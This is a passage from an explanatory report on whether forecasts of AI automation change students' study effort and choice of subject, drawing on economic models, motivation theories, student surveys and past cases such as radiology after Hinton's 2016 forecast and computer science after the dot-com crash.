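If students generally respond this way, forecasts like Amodei's may affect them more than a prediction of falling salaries, because they suggest that a first job will be harder to get. In Huseynov's experiment, too, a gloomy text about AI did not change the salaries students expected, but it made them less confident of earning more than the typical graduate.

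The effect that Ersoy and Speer found is tiny. A student who became 29 percentage points more confident that a major would lead to work after graduation became only 0.29 points more likely to choose it, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. Better employment prospects ten years after graduation made students less likely to choose a major, which is hard to explain. That result disappeared in an analysis of only each student's favourite major, but the result for first jobs remained. There was no control group, and students answered the same question about their plans ten times in about an hour. The study is a good reason to ask about jobs and pay separately in future experiments, but weak evidence that only one of them matters.

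### Competition for fewer jobs

In the model, pay depends only on a student's own skill. But if 100 graduates apply for 60 jobs, each graduate's prospects also depend on how their skill compares with the others', so a shortage of jobs can make students work harder.

Suppose that getting a job is worth 1,000 in the model's units. While jobs are plentiful, one more unit of effort raises a student's chance of getting one by one percentage point, which adds 10 to the reward for that unit. In the first row of the table, the best effort at a 10% chance of automation would be 10.2. If the chance of automation rises to 50% and jobs become so scarce that a unit of effort raises the chance of getting one by five points, the best effort is 11.0. The student works harder even though the skill itself will probably pay less. If a unit of effort raised the chance of getting a job by only three points, the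 best effort would fall to 9.0.

This pressure is strongest for students near the borderline. Someone ranked third out of 100 will get a job anyway, and someone ranked 95th may decide that no realistic amount of work would be enough. The same forecast could lead students in the middle of a class to study more and those at the bottom to give up, with little change in the average amount of studying.

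This extra effort may not be good for students. In Kuhle's model, technology multiplies differences in skill, so each extra point of skill is worth more than the last. Kuhle uses IQ as a rough measure of skill and compares it with US household incomes. For someone with an IQ of 115, one more point was worth about $4,500 a year in 1975 and $16,600 in 2024, after inflation. When some of that income comes from beating rivals rather than producing more, students spend more on education than is good for them as a group. In an extreme case, more than half end up worse off than if they had spent nothing.

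By Kuhle's formula, that extreme case requires technology to magnify differences in skill more than twice as strongly as it did in 2024. The model also includes no robots. It describes a future in which AI gives the best workers an even greater advantage, but a student who expects AI to do those workers' jobs too has no such advantage to compete for.

Competition can also weaken if other students believe the forecast and abandon accounting. If enough of them left to make accountants scarce, and that raised w from 100 to 140, the best effort at a 50% chance of automation would be 8.0 instead of 6.0.

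### Courses that outlast the forecast

A longer course gives AI more time to take over a skill before the student earns anything from it. Suppose a student thinks that each year there is a 10% chance that AI will take over a skill, if it has not done so already. The chance that this happens before the course ends is 10% for a one-year course, 34% for a four-year course and 57% for eight years of medical training. With the numbers from the first row of the table, the best effort falls from 9.2 to 7.2 and then to 5.4, although the student's view of AI is the same in each case. Including the risk after graduation would lower these effort figures further.

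A forecast of automation should discourage applicants more than final-year students. If automation has not happened yet, someone with one year left on a four-year course faces a 10% chance of it happening before they graduate, compared with 34% for someone just starting.

Discounting reduces the expected loss when automation is years away. If a qualification raises pay by the same amount every year for 40 years, and AI eliminates the benefit after ten, the graduate loses three-quarters of the years of extra pay. But at a discount rate of 5%, those years make up only about 55% of the present value of the extra pay, because earlier pay is worth more than later pay.

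There is evidence that people plan their education around how long they can use it. Huntington disease is an inherited disorder of the nervous system that usually appears in middle age and shortens life. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk of the disease. Those who turned out to carry the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10% less college attendance.

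That is a strong response, and it supports Ben-Porath's theory. But automation should have a smaller effect on total learning than a fatal illness does, because the illness shortens the time a person can use every skill, while a student who expects AI to take over one skill can learn another.

### General skills and the value of waiting

*Precautionary demand for education, inequality, and technological progress* (Gould, Moav and Weinberg, 2001) models general skills as insurance against new technology that strikes different industries at random. New technology destroys the value of skills tied to the old technology faster than the value of general skills. The less predictable the changes are, the more people want general education as a precaution, and the paper reports a significant effect of this kind in its data. *Skill obsolescence and wage inequality within education groups* (2002),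 by the same economists, counts education as a general skill, so uncertainty about technology could be an argument for going to college. In their model, though, workers whose industry is hit can take their general skills to one that isn't, which would not help if AI affected most office work at about the same time.

The most durable general skill may be the ability to learn new things. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) cites the economist Theodore Schultz, who argued in 1975 that even primary schooling helps people recognise new kinds of problems and learn to solve them. The paper also notes that graduates would cope better with change even if adaptability were innate, because fast learners tend to stay in education longer. In that case, another year of college would not make any particular student more adaptable.

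Students can also put off specialising. Suppose a specialised course is worth 20 if AI automates the skill and 100 if it doesn't, while a broad course is worth 70 either way. With a 50% chance of automation, the specialised course is worth 60 on average, so the broad one is better. But a student who could find out by waiting a year would take the broad course if AI automated the skill and the specialised one if it didn't, for an average of 85. Waiting is therefore worth 15, minus whatever the student loses by the delay. If the chance of automation were only 10%, waiting would be worth just 5 before subtracting that loss.

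A school-leaver who delays studying for a year to see how AI develops benefits only if the year brings an answer, and the wait could be much longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier and closer together, but that experts still disagree for good reasons and may continue to disagree until events show who is right. It advises AI laboratories and research funders not to wait for a consensus, and to favour investments that would be useful in several possible futures.

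Students can keep their options open more easily while they are still studying. At Loyola Marymount, 78% of new students declare a major when they arrive, and about a fifth of those have changed it by the start of their third year.

### The cost of a wrong guess

A student can be wrong by ignoring a forecast that comes true or by believing one that doesn't. With the numbers from the first row of the table, a student certain that AI would not automate the skill would choose an effort of 10, and one certain that it would would choose 2. Either student, if wrong, ends up 320 worse off than with the best choice of effort. A student who thinks the chances are even and chooses 6 loses only 80 either way, which is an argument against acting on any forecast as though it were certain.

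The two mistakes feel different, however. A student who believes a false forecast still comes out 180 ahead and may never notice what was lost, while a student who ignores a correct one ends up 300 below zero after years of work that brought little reward. Enjoyment changes this more than anything else in the model. If v is 60, a student who ignores a correct forecast breaks even.

Schools can make the same mistakes on behalf of their students. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models a planner who divides class time between two skills. AI makes one of them easier to teach but also lowers what it pays at work. A naive planner overlooks the fall in pay and spends too much time on that skill, and the mismatch grows as AI improves. The model shows how ignoring a correct forecast does harm, but it doesn't test the forecast itself, because it assumes that the fall in pay outweighs the help with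 teaching.

Outside the model, students can change their effort over time. They can cut back next term if the evidence for automation gets stronger, but catching up is often harder. A first-year engineering student who neglects calculus will struggle in every later course that uses it, whereas one who studies calculus and then changes plans has lost a few months. In subjects that build on earlier material, an uncertain student therefore has more reason to work hard at the beginning than in the model, where the losses are equal at 320.

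## How expected automation changes motivation

The economists' effort model treats pay and enjoyment as separate amounts that a student adds together. Psychologists distinguish more reasons for working and have found that some of these reasons affect one another. Two of their theories help explain why the same forecast might discourage one student but have no effect on another.

### Expecting to succeed and valuing the result

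Jacquelynne Eccles and colleagues proposed expectancy-value theory in 1983 and first studied it in children learning mathematics. Wigfield and Eccles (2000), in *Expectancy–Value Theory of Achievement Motivation*, explain that people's choices, persistence and performance depend on how well they expect to do at a task and how much they value it. Value has four parts. Intrinsic value is the enjoyment of the task, and attainment value is the importance of doing well at it, which later work ties to a person's identity. Utility value is how the task fits into future plans, as when a student takes a maths class because a science degree requires it. Cost is the effort and emotional strain the task involves, along with the other activities the student gives up to do it.

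*From Expectancy-Value Theory to Situated Expectancy-Value Theory* (2020) adds "situated" to the theory's name. Researchers who use the newer version stress that students' beliefs about whether they can succeed at a task and whether it is worth doing depend on their circumstances, so these beliefs can change when a new tool or piece of news arrives.

| Belief | How an accounting student might put it | What a forecast that AI will do accounting could change |
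|---|---|---|
| Expecting to succeed | "I can pass this course" | Little, because the forecast is about jobs |
| Interest | "I like working out where the money went" | Little directly, though the work may feel less special |
| Importance to identity | "I'm the one who is good with figures" | Possibly a lot, if the student's self-image depends on the profession |
| Usefulness | "I need this to become an accountant" | A lot, downwards if AI substitutes for the skill and upwards if it complements it |
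| Cost | "I could be out earning money" | The hours are the same but may seem a worse bargain |

In expectancy-value theory, expecting to succeed means expecting to do well in the subject itself. Wigfield and Eccles measured this by asking children how well they expected to do in maths that year, not whether maths would be useful to them later. A student can be sure of passing a tax law exam and still doubt that any firm will want the knowledge. According to the theory, that doubt makes the subject seem less useful to the student but need not affect the student's confidence.

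Wigfield and Eccles found that children's expectations of success in mathematics better predicted their later grades, while the value they placed on the subject better predicted whether they kept taking it. A forecast that only makes a subject seem less useful might therefore lead students to drop it without much reducing the work of those who stay. This inference is tentative because it rests on correlations among schoolchildren who had no chatbot to do their homework.

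Children's belief in their own ability also declined as they moved through school long before ChatGPT existed. If a teacher finds that older pupils are less confident than younger ones today, that doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

### Why the reason for studying matters

In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) base their self-determination theory on three psychological needs they consider innate: feeling that one acts by choice (autonomy), feeling effective (competence), and feeling connected to other people (relatedness). The theory holds that the kind of motivation matters as well as the amount.

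Intrinsic motivation, wanting to learn something for its own sake, is the most autonomous kind. People also work for reasons outside the subject, and Deci and Ryan rank these by how fully people have accepted them as their own. Someone might study statistics because she believes understanding evidence is important, because she would be ashamed to fail, or only because an employer wants the certificate. She may work equally hard in all three cases, but Deci and Ryan expect effort that depends entirely on a reward to fade once the reward is gone, and effort based on a value she shares to last longer.

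Amotivation is the complete absence of intention to act. People are likely to become amotivated when they feel incapable or feel they have no control over the outcome they want. A student who thinks "I could master this, but it won't get me a job" still feels capable but no longer feels in control of the outcome.

Both theories therefore imply that a forecast of automation will reduce motivation most among students who study mainly for a job. An accounting student who works only for the future salary has no reason to continue if she believes the salary will disappear, while a classmate who enjoys the subject or wants to keep the books for the family shop still has one. Job-minded students may be common. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What? (2026)* reports that when computing teachers at a workshop on assessment asked themselves how they had known that students were motivated before AI, they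 mentioned employment and careers first and most often. This was the teachers' impression, not a survey of students.

Students who care mostly about jobs may also respond to a forecast by working harder, if they think extra work will improve their chances. Amotivation should follow only if they believe the forecast and see no alternative, such as another subject or a specialism that AI cannot yet handle. The prediction is that job-minded students will react most strongly, either by working harder or by losing motivation.

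A forecast could also weaken students' interest in a subject, which is fixed in the economists' model. In experiments that Deci and Ryan review, threats, deadlines and surveillance made people less interested in activities they had previously enjoyed. Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci had people compete at solving puzzles, and those under pressure to win were less interested in the puzzles afterwards than those who competed without that pressure. Fiercer competition for jobs could therefore make students work harder but enjoy the subject less.

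The effect on competence is harder to predict. Criticism tends to reduce interest, and a student might hear "a machine will soon do this better than you" as criticism. But a comparison with AI can also be flattering. PsyPost's *Artificial confidence* describes seven experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain, in which people felt more creative after seeing work labelled as AI's. They may have thought AI was easier to beat than another person. Relatedness probably matters less here, since Deci and Ryan think it affects interest less directly and point out that people happily play solitaire alone.

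### Engineering students who doubted programming's future

The 13 students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* were studying MATLAB, a programming language that engineers use for calculations. Researchers interviewed each student for about half an hour in the last weeks of the autumn 2025 term. They showed each one a one-minute video of AI writing code, then asked questions covering every part of expectancy-value theory.

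Six students questioned whether programming skills were losing their value, and seven still considered them essential. Three argued that AI made it more important to understand programming. One student thought much of the course might not be useful "within a couple of years" but was still worth learning as a foundation for the near term. No students said AI had changed their identity or personal values.

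Among these 13 students, believing that programming had a future was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing the work themselves. Seven limited their use of AI to protect their learning, including at least two who thought programming was becoming less important. One of those two called AI's abilities "really demotivating" but kept writing code unaided and thought the results were better for it. Another student thought it was important to know MATLAB thoroughly because it was an industry standard, but pasted code into a chatbot whenever the code didn't work immediately.

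All seven students who kept to their limits on AI use described effort as a personal value. That fits the theory's claim that a subject can matter to people for reasons other than its usefulness. But five of the seven had programmed before taking the course, while the students who used AI more heavily were all beginners. Experience may have made it easier for those five to live up to their values.

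The study is only indirect evidence about the effect of job forecasts, because the students were reacting to a tool they could already use, and the interviewer asked them to consider what it meant for their careers. Six of them felt that AI's speed made their own hours less worthwhile, which can happen even when the job market is healthy. Programming was also a side skill for them, and a future civil engineer who hears that AI will replace programmers can still expect a career in civil engineering.

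### Computing students who took on more training

*Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 computer science students at the University of Toronto, 18 undergraduates and seven master's students. More than half said that AI had discouraged them from going into software engineering or development. One first-year student asked "is this even worth it?" about the whole degree.

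Most reacted by training more or by training for something different. Several took extra courses in AI or considered graduate school. One added a physics major to work in quantum computing, which seemed harder to automate. In a short questionnaire, 28 students rated statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. The average rating was 4.8 for having learned, or wanting to learn, more within their field because of AI, and 2.6 for having decided against courses they had previously wanted to take.

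The same questionnaire suggests that anxiety was less widespread than the paper's title implies. Farooqi and colleagues report that 23 of the 28 respondents rated their stress about their careers at 4 or higher, but 12 of those chose 4, the neutral answer, and only 11 chose 5 or higher.

Some students did the extra study reluctantly. One was specialising in AI but would "probably not be doing the AI focus" if the technology had not changed the industry so much. Another disliked studying AI and its algorithms but felt obliged to. Six of the seven international students felt pressure to find a job so that they could stay in Canada. In Deci and Ryan's terms, these students were motivated, but largely by outside pressure. If the promised jobs fail to appear, their effort may not last. One of the master's students was already worried that too many people might enter the AI industry, and another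 that big companies might lay them off anyway.

These interviews come closer to showing the effect of a forecast, because the students were talking about jobs they expected to lose. But many had drawn their conclusions from news of layoffs and a difficult job market, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI leaders' statements from that of employers' actions. It had no comparison group, and students who answered a flyer may have been unusually worried. It also did not measure study time. Someone who takes an extra AI course may spend fewer hours on other courses, leaving the total amount of learning unchanged.

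### Less effort after AI has done the work

The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues measured behavior, which the interviews could not. The American and Dutch adults who believed AI had written the slogans were 3.4 percentage points less likely to add one of their own, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from under one point to about six.

Most of the drop in effort occurred in the Netherlands, where it was between 4 and 5 points. In the United States it was less than 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. The summary Brookings published describes the effects as similar in both countries, which is true of how meaningful people found the task but less true of their effort. The difference between the countries could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that Americans' effort is unaffected.

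Participants rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. As a group, they contributed less even though they thought there was more room for improvement. If students behave similarly, a forecast of automation might discourage them just by making them feel that nobody needs their contribution, even if they don't consider AI better than themselves.

Another experiment found no such loss of effort. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the same short story, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Those given the AI label thought less of the story, but they spent as long reading it as the others and were as willing to pay or work to finish it. Some participants then did a one-minute typing task to reach the ending. According to Nikolova and colleagues, they typed about 19% more words if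 they thought AI had written the story. Only people who had chosen to continue did the typing, so this does not directly contradict the slogan result.

Neither experiment came close to testing how people respond to a job forecast. The label described work that AI had supposedly already done, and neither experiment mentioned employment. The effort consisted of one slogan or a minute's typing, whereas students work for years because learning changes what they will be able to do later. The results make it plausible that people put in less effort when AI has taken over the creative part of a task, but they are weak evidence about whether a law student would read fewer cases after hearing such a forecast.

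### What surveys of AI anxiety can show

Larger studies usually measure AI anxiety, a broad term for worry about AI and its consequences. For *Artificial intelligence anxiety and academic burnout among Chinese postgraduate students*, Long, Xiong and Li (2026) surveyed 1,501 postgraduates in Guangxi, southern China. Those with more AI anxiety also reported more burnout, meaning exhaustion, cynicism about their studies and little sense of achievement. The correlation was 0.387, which means the two measures share about 15% of their variation (0.387 squared).

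Zhang, Shi and Lu (2026), in *The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students*, found a weaker link among 1,484 Chinese students. Students who were more anxious about AI tended to be less motivated, but the correlation was −0.175, so anxiety accounted for about 3% of the variation in motivation.

Neither survey measured fear of job loss separately. Long and colleagues used a scale that combines this fear with other worries, such as having to learn about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked four questions about anxiety over using AI in learning, so a student who is comfortable with chatbots but convinced that they will destroy the legal profession could get a low score.

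The surveys also cannot show that anxiety reduces motivation. Students who are already exhausted may find every new demand more threatening, including AI. Students who tend to worry will probably report more AI anxiety, stress and burnout, even if none of these causes the others. Long and colleagues describe a path from AI anxiety to stress, then brooding, then burnout. But they asked about all four at the same time, and acknowledge that brooding could come before stress. The earlier survey linking students' perceptions of AI to lower engagement has the same weakness.

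Combining several worries may even hide opposite effects. Farooqi and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues separated anxiety about having to learn AI from anxiety about losing a job to it. Anxiety about learning was associated with lower motivation, especially intrinsic motivation, while anxiety about jobs was associated with higher extrinsic motivation, the desire to study for an outside reward. The result for job anxiety is the survey finding most closely related to job forecasts, and it agrees with what many of the Toronto students described.

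Confidence may help explain why some students work harder and others give up. According to *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students*, some research links AI anxiety to lower engagement, while other research finds that it can accompany stronger motivation when students feel capable or can see how to cope. In interviews reported in *The influencing factors, diversification trends, and motivation-enhancement strategies of learning motivation*, digital media students in China who doubted their abilities feared that AI would replace them, and some avoided practical training or put off assignments. One said that many students did not want to go to class because AI could produce interactive and 3D content immediately.

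That is the most direct account of the feared effect, and it resembles amotivation as Deci and Ryan define it. But it is one student's explanation of other students' behavior, and those students may also have stayed in bed for more ordinary reasons.

### Writing about why a subject is useful

If forecasts discourage students mainly by making a subject seem less useful, teachers could help them find its uses. Chris Hulleman and Judith Harackiewicz tested a simple way to do this in a randomised trial of 262 high school science students, published in *Science* in 2009. During the term, some students wrote short pieces about how the material related to their lives, while the others summarised it. Among students who had expected to do badly, those who wrote about their lives became more interested in science and got better grades. More confident students did not benefit in the same way.

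Harackiewicz and colleagues published a larger trial in 2016 with 1,040 university students taking introductory biology. The exercise, which consisted of a few writing assignments, most helped students from under-represented ethnic minorities whose parents had not completed a degree. It raised their grades by about half a point on a four-point scale, or 0.55 standard deviations.

Later trials have not always reproduced these gains, and the students who benefit vary. In the 2009 study, the benefit depended on students' expectations of success, while in the 2016 study it depended mostly on their family background and ethnicity. Researchers who compare enough groups will often find one that improved by chance, so a school can't count on the exercise to raise grades by half a point. The exercise is cheap enough to be worth trying even if the usual benefit is much smaller.

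How students learn about a subject's uses also affects their motivation. In laboratory experiments published in 2015, Elizabeth Canning and Harackiewicz taught people a method of mental arithmetic. People who lacked confidence became less interested and performed worse when told that the method was useful, but having them think of uses themselves helped. When the researchers supplied examples, unconfident people benefited more from those about everyday life than from those about school and careers.

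That result is encouraging for teachers whose students doubt that a skill will still lead to a job. An accounting student who no longer expects to become an accountant can still write about checking a payslip or deciding whether a friend's business is a good investment. Accounting would still have these uses if the jobs disappeared, although they may not justify four years of study.

Nobody appears to have tested the exercise on students who have just heard that AI will make the subject unnecessary. The trials described here all took place before ChatGPT was released, when students writing about the uses of biology had little reason to think those uses would soon disappear. A student who believes the forecast might struggle to think of any uses and end up more discouraged than before. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* recommends linking programming to the work that engineers will do, but did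 not test whether this helps.

One related idea from teachers at the computing workshop was to set exam questions that resemble job interview questions, so that students could see the connection with hiring. This might motivate students who still expect to be hired, but would do little for those who don't. Another was to present AI as a tool that produces both good and bad results, so students need to understand the basics to catch its mistakes. That argument is convincing only as long as graduates can find mistakes that another AI system would miss.

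Self-determination theory suggests being frank about the uncertainty. Deci and three colleagues tested how to help people see the point of a boring task. They varied whether people heard a good reason for doing it, whether the experimenter admitted that it was dull, and whether the instructions emphasised choice. A teacher could similarly admit that some uses of a skill may disappear, explain which ones seem likely to last, and let students choose which to write about. They would probably have to write in class, because otherwise they could hand in a chatbot's page on why accounting matters without thinking of any reasons themselves.

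## How students responded to earlier automation

Earlier cases of automation are old enough to show how students responded and whether they were right. In some places machines had already replaced local workers, while in others students had only heard that jobs would disappear. Actual losses and forecasts can lead young people to make opposite choices, depending on whether the threatened jobs require a degree.

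### Industrial robots and college enrolment

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023), in *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, found that each additional factory robot adopted in a US local labour market led four more people to enrol in college. Most of the increase was at community colleges, which mainly offer two-year courses. Graduates also moved towards more applied fields.

Simply comparing areas with many and few robots could be misleading, because a booming region might buy robots and send more people to college for unrelated reasons. Di Giacomo and Lerch avoided this by using differences in robot adoption that came from outside the local area. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, explain one way to do so. They studied 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014, and began by predicting how many robots each district would gain if every industry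 installed them at the same rate throughout the country:

predicted robots per 1,000 workers = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per 1,000 workers nationally)

Suppose that 20% of a district's workers make cars, an industry that added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, and nobody else there works in an industry that uses robots. The prediction is then 20 robots per 1,000 workers, regardless of how many robots local managers bought. A surge in demand for German cars could still distort the comparison, since it might bring both robots and better jobs. Dauth and colleagues therefore relied on the part of the prediction explained by robot purchases in the same industries in seven other European countries. Those purchases are more likely to reflect improvements in robots.

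Each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers raised the share of young workers with a university degree by 0.11 percentage points and lowered the share with an apprenticeship by 0.09 points. The average district gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies that the share with a degree rose by about half a point over 20 years. This increase is small, and its margin of error extends almost to zero. Some of it may be due to migration, because service firms in these districts attracted workers from other regions, possibly including young graduates. The increase also doesn't necessarily mean that young Germans learned more, since apprentices are learning too.

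Robots did not reduce total employment in Germany. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a better job, while factories hired fewer new workers. Firms in the United States and France seem to have adjusted similarly in occupations exposed to AI.

### Why a lost job and a forecast can have opposite effects

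Di Giacomo and Lerch attribute the rise in American enrolment mainly to a fall in the wages people give up while they study, and to a lesser extent to an increase in the extra pay that graduates earn.

Suppose a school-leaver can earn $30,000 a year in a factory. A two-year course would raise her later pay by $1,500 a year for 30 years, or $45,000 in total. Ignoring fees and discounting, the course costs her $60,000 in lost wages, so it isn't worth taking. If robots take the factory job and she can find only part-time work at $15,000 a year, the course costs her $30,000 and becomes worth taking, even though it raises her later pay by no more than before.

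A forecast that AI will take over graduate jobs can make studying less attractive by lowering the gain in pay a student expects. If she now expects only half the gain, or $22,500, the course no longer makes up for the $30,000 in wages she gives up to take it. Those wages stay the same, because a prediction about 2030 doesn't reduce what a local employer pays an 18-year-old today.

Actual job losses caused by AI could still increase enrolment. If AI took over the call-centre work that people do straight after school, they would give up less by going to college, as factory workers did. A graduate who cannot find an office job likewise gives up less by staying on for a master's degree. Whether AI raises or lowers enrolment may therefore depend on whether it first affects jobs that require a degree or jobs that don't.

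College also helped people avoid competing with robots. In an LSE blog article, Di Giacomo and Lerch noted that graduates often do cognitive and social work, which was harder to automate. AI can now do much of the cognitive work, so college may not protect people as well. The robot studies are good evidence that people can respond to automation by studying more, but they did not test the effect of forecasts. Many of the people in these studies could see for themselves that the local factory was hiring fewer workers.

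### What medical students said about radiology

Radiology is the clearest example of students reacting to a forecast before any jobs had disappeared. Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans treats Hinton's prediction and his advice as separate claims.

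Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed 322 students in March 2018 for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019). Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because they were anxious about AI. Students who had spent more time around radiology, or were confident that they understood AI, were less anxious.

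That one-sixth is probably only 12 to 14 people, because 70 respondents named radiology as their first choice. Those 70 were 22% of the sample, while less than 5% of actual applicants for Canadian training places put radiology first, so the survey evidently attracted many people with a particular interest in the subject. Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee also arrived at one-sixth when they surveyed students at 32 American medical schools for *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*. The agreement makes the Canadian figure more believable, though both surveys depend on students' judgments of what they would have chosen without AI.

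*Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reported that 49% of 484 students agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology, and 27% disagreed. Students who were never going to become radiologists could also agree, so this doesn't mean that radiology lost half its applicants. Sit and colleagues blamed "certain ardent proponents of AI" and the popular media, but the survey did not ask students where they got their ideas.

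Only 45 of the British students had received any teaching about AI, and they were more willing to consider radiology than the others. The teaching may have reassured them, but Sit and colleagues point out that students already interested in radiology are more likely to seek information about AI. None of the teaching was compulsory, so the survey cannot separate these explanations.

A more recent Canadian survey suggests that the fear persists. According to the company RT Medical, the survey covered 401 students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. These figures may be unreliable, because RT Medical also reports that AI had influenced 91% and had not influenced 33%, which total more than 100%.

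### Whether students stopped applying

American interest in radiology was falling before Hinton made his forecast. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* reports that it dropped every year from 2009 to 2013. In Canada, the share of applicants who put radiology first also fell, from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2020, although the total number who applied for it hardly changed. Because the decline began years before the forecast, it is weak evidence that the forecast discouraged applicants.

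In the United States, medical graduates compete for training places through a national process called the Match. Competition for radiology places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, according to *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues. It should have fallen if students had taken Hinton's advice immediately. The Association of Program Directors in Radiology's *Matching Plan Committee Notification* gives later figures for diagnostic radiology, the main branch of the specialty.

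| Year of Match | Training places | Places per 100 applicants | Unfilled places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 61 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 60 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 52 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |

Competition eased until 2020, became fiercer until 2023 and then eased again. A single forecast from 2016 cannot easily explain all these changes.

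The recent fall fits better with fear of AI. Radiology had 15.5% fewer applicants for the 2026 Match than at its 2023 peak, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2% over the same period. Students in the peak year had applied in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. However, hardly any radiology places went unfilled in 2022 and 2023, so later students may have avoided the specialty because it had become hard to get into. The APDR figures can't separate these two reasons.

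Counting applications instead of people would exaggerate the decline. The average programme received 947 applications for the 2023 Match and 639 for 2026, a fall of about a third, partly because each applicant sent about 20% fewer applications. APDR attributes that 20% drop to a new system that lets applicants tell programmes which ones they prefer.

Applicants still far outnumbered places. APDR expected 35 to 40 places to go unfilled in 2026, or about 3% of the total. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported that diagnostic and interventional radiology programmes together offered 1,478 places that year, 5% more than the year before. When places are scarce, a forecast can discourage many students without reducing the number who train, because others take their places.

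In Britain, NHS England recorded 1,090 applications for 291 first-year radiology posts in 2018, or about four per post. By 2025 there were 4,011 applications for 356 posts, or about 11 per post, according to Pye (2025), in *'Grim' career prospects*. Competition across all specialties more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, so this increase probably has little to do with radiology itself. Still, the discouragement that some students reported to Sit and colleagues did not lead to a shortage of applicants. Some of those students may have changed their minds, while others may have become surgeons or GPs as they had always intended.

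### What happened to radiologists

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, American hospitals are short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026, 7,469 radiologist jobs were advertised, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, Lohr (2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, had grown by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400.

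Radiologists use AI a lot, but many of the tools detect only one thing, such as a lump in a breast. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and use a patient's medical history to interpret images. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper. This resembles the Jevons paradox that Amodei mentioned in 2026, but an ageing population and wider health insurance also increased demand.

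Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage of radiologists. The forecast probably did little to cause that shortage, since programmes filled nearly all their training places every year. Even in 2020, the worst year in the table, only 35 of 1,146 places stayed empty. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, while the number of practising radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022.

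Following Hinton's advice could still have cost an individual money. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so someone who began in 2017 would have finished in 2022 or 2023 and could now be earning a very high salary. Most students who turned away from radiology presumably became doctors anyway, so they lost much less than that full salary.

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. His explanation is a reasonable defense of the prediction but not of the advice, because a student deciding whether to train needed to know about the whole job.

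Radiology is a good reason to doubt that people should avoid a career just because AI can do one of its tasks. It is a much weaker reason to expect other office jobs to survive, since few of them have a law or an insurer that requires a qualified person to sign off the work. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks radiology is a hopeful sign for most jobs, unless AI becomes able to do all of a job's tasks. The case also doesn't show whether predictions about AI reduce students' effort, because a medical student who gave up on radiology still had to pass the same exams to become any other kind of doctor.

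### Computer science after the dot-com crash

Computer science students in the early 2000s saw programmers lose their jobs as many internet companies collapsed in 2000 and 2001. In November 2002, the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million American service jobs would move to lower-wage countries such as India by 2015. Newspaper writers soon asked whether programming still had a future in the United States.

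The number of new computer science majors at American universities that award doctorates in computing fell by half, from about 16,000 in autumn 2000 to 7,900 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. The number of degrees fell a few years later, because students take about four years to graduate. US Department of Education figures put bachelor's degrees in computing at about 59,500 in 2003–04 and 38,000 in 2008–09, and the number did not return to its earlier peak until 2014–15.

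Over the five years in which computing degrees fell by 36%, the total number of bachelor's degrees rose by about 14%, so most students who avoided computing seem to have studied something else. The figures do not measure how hard the remaining computing students worked.

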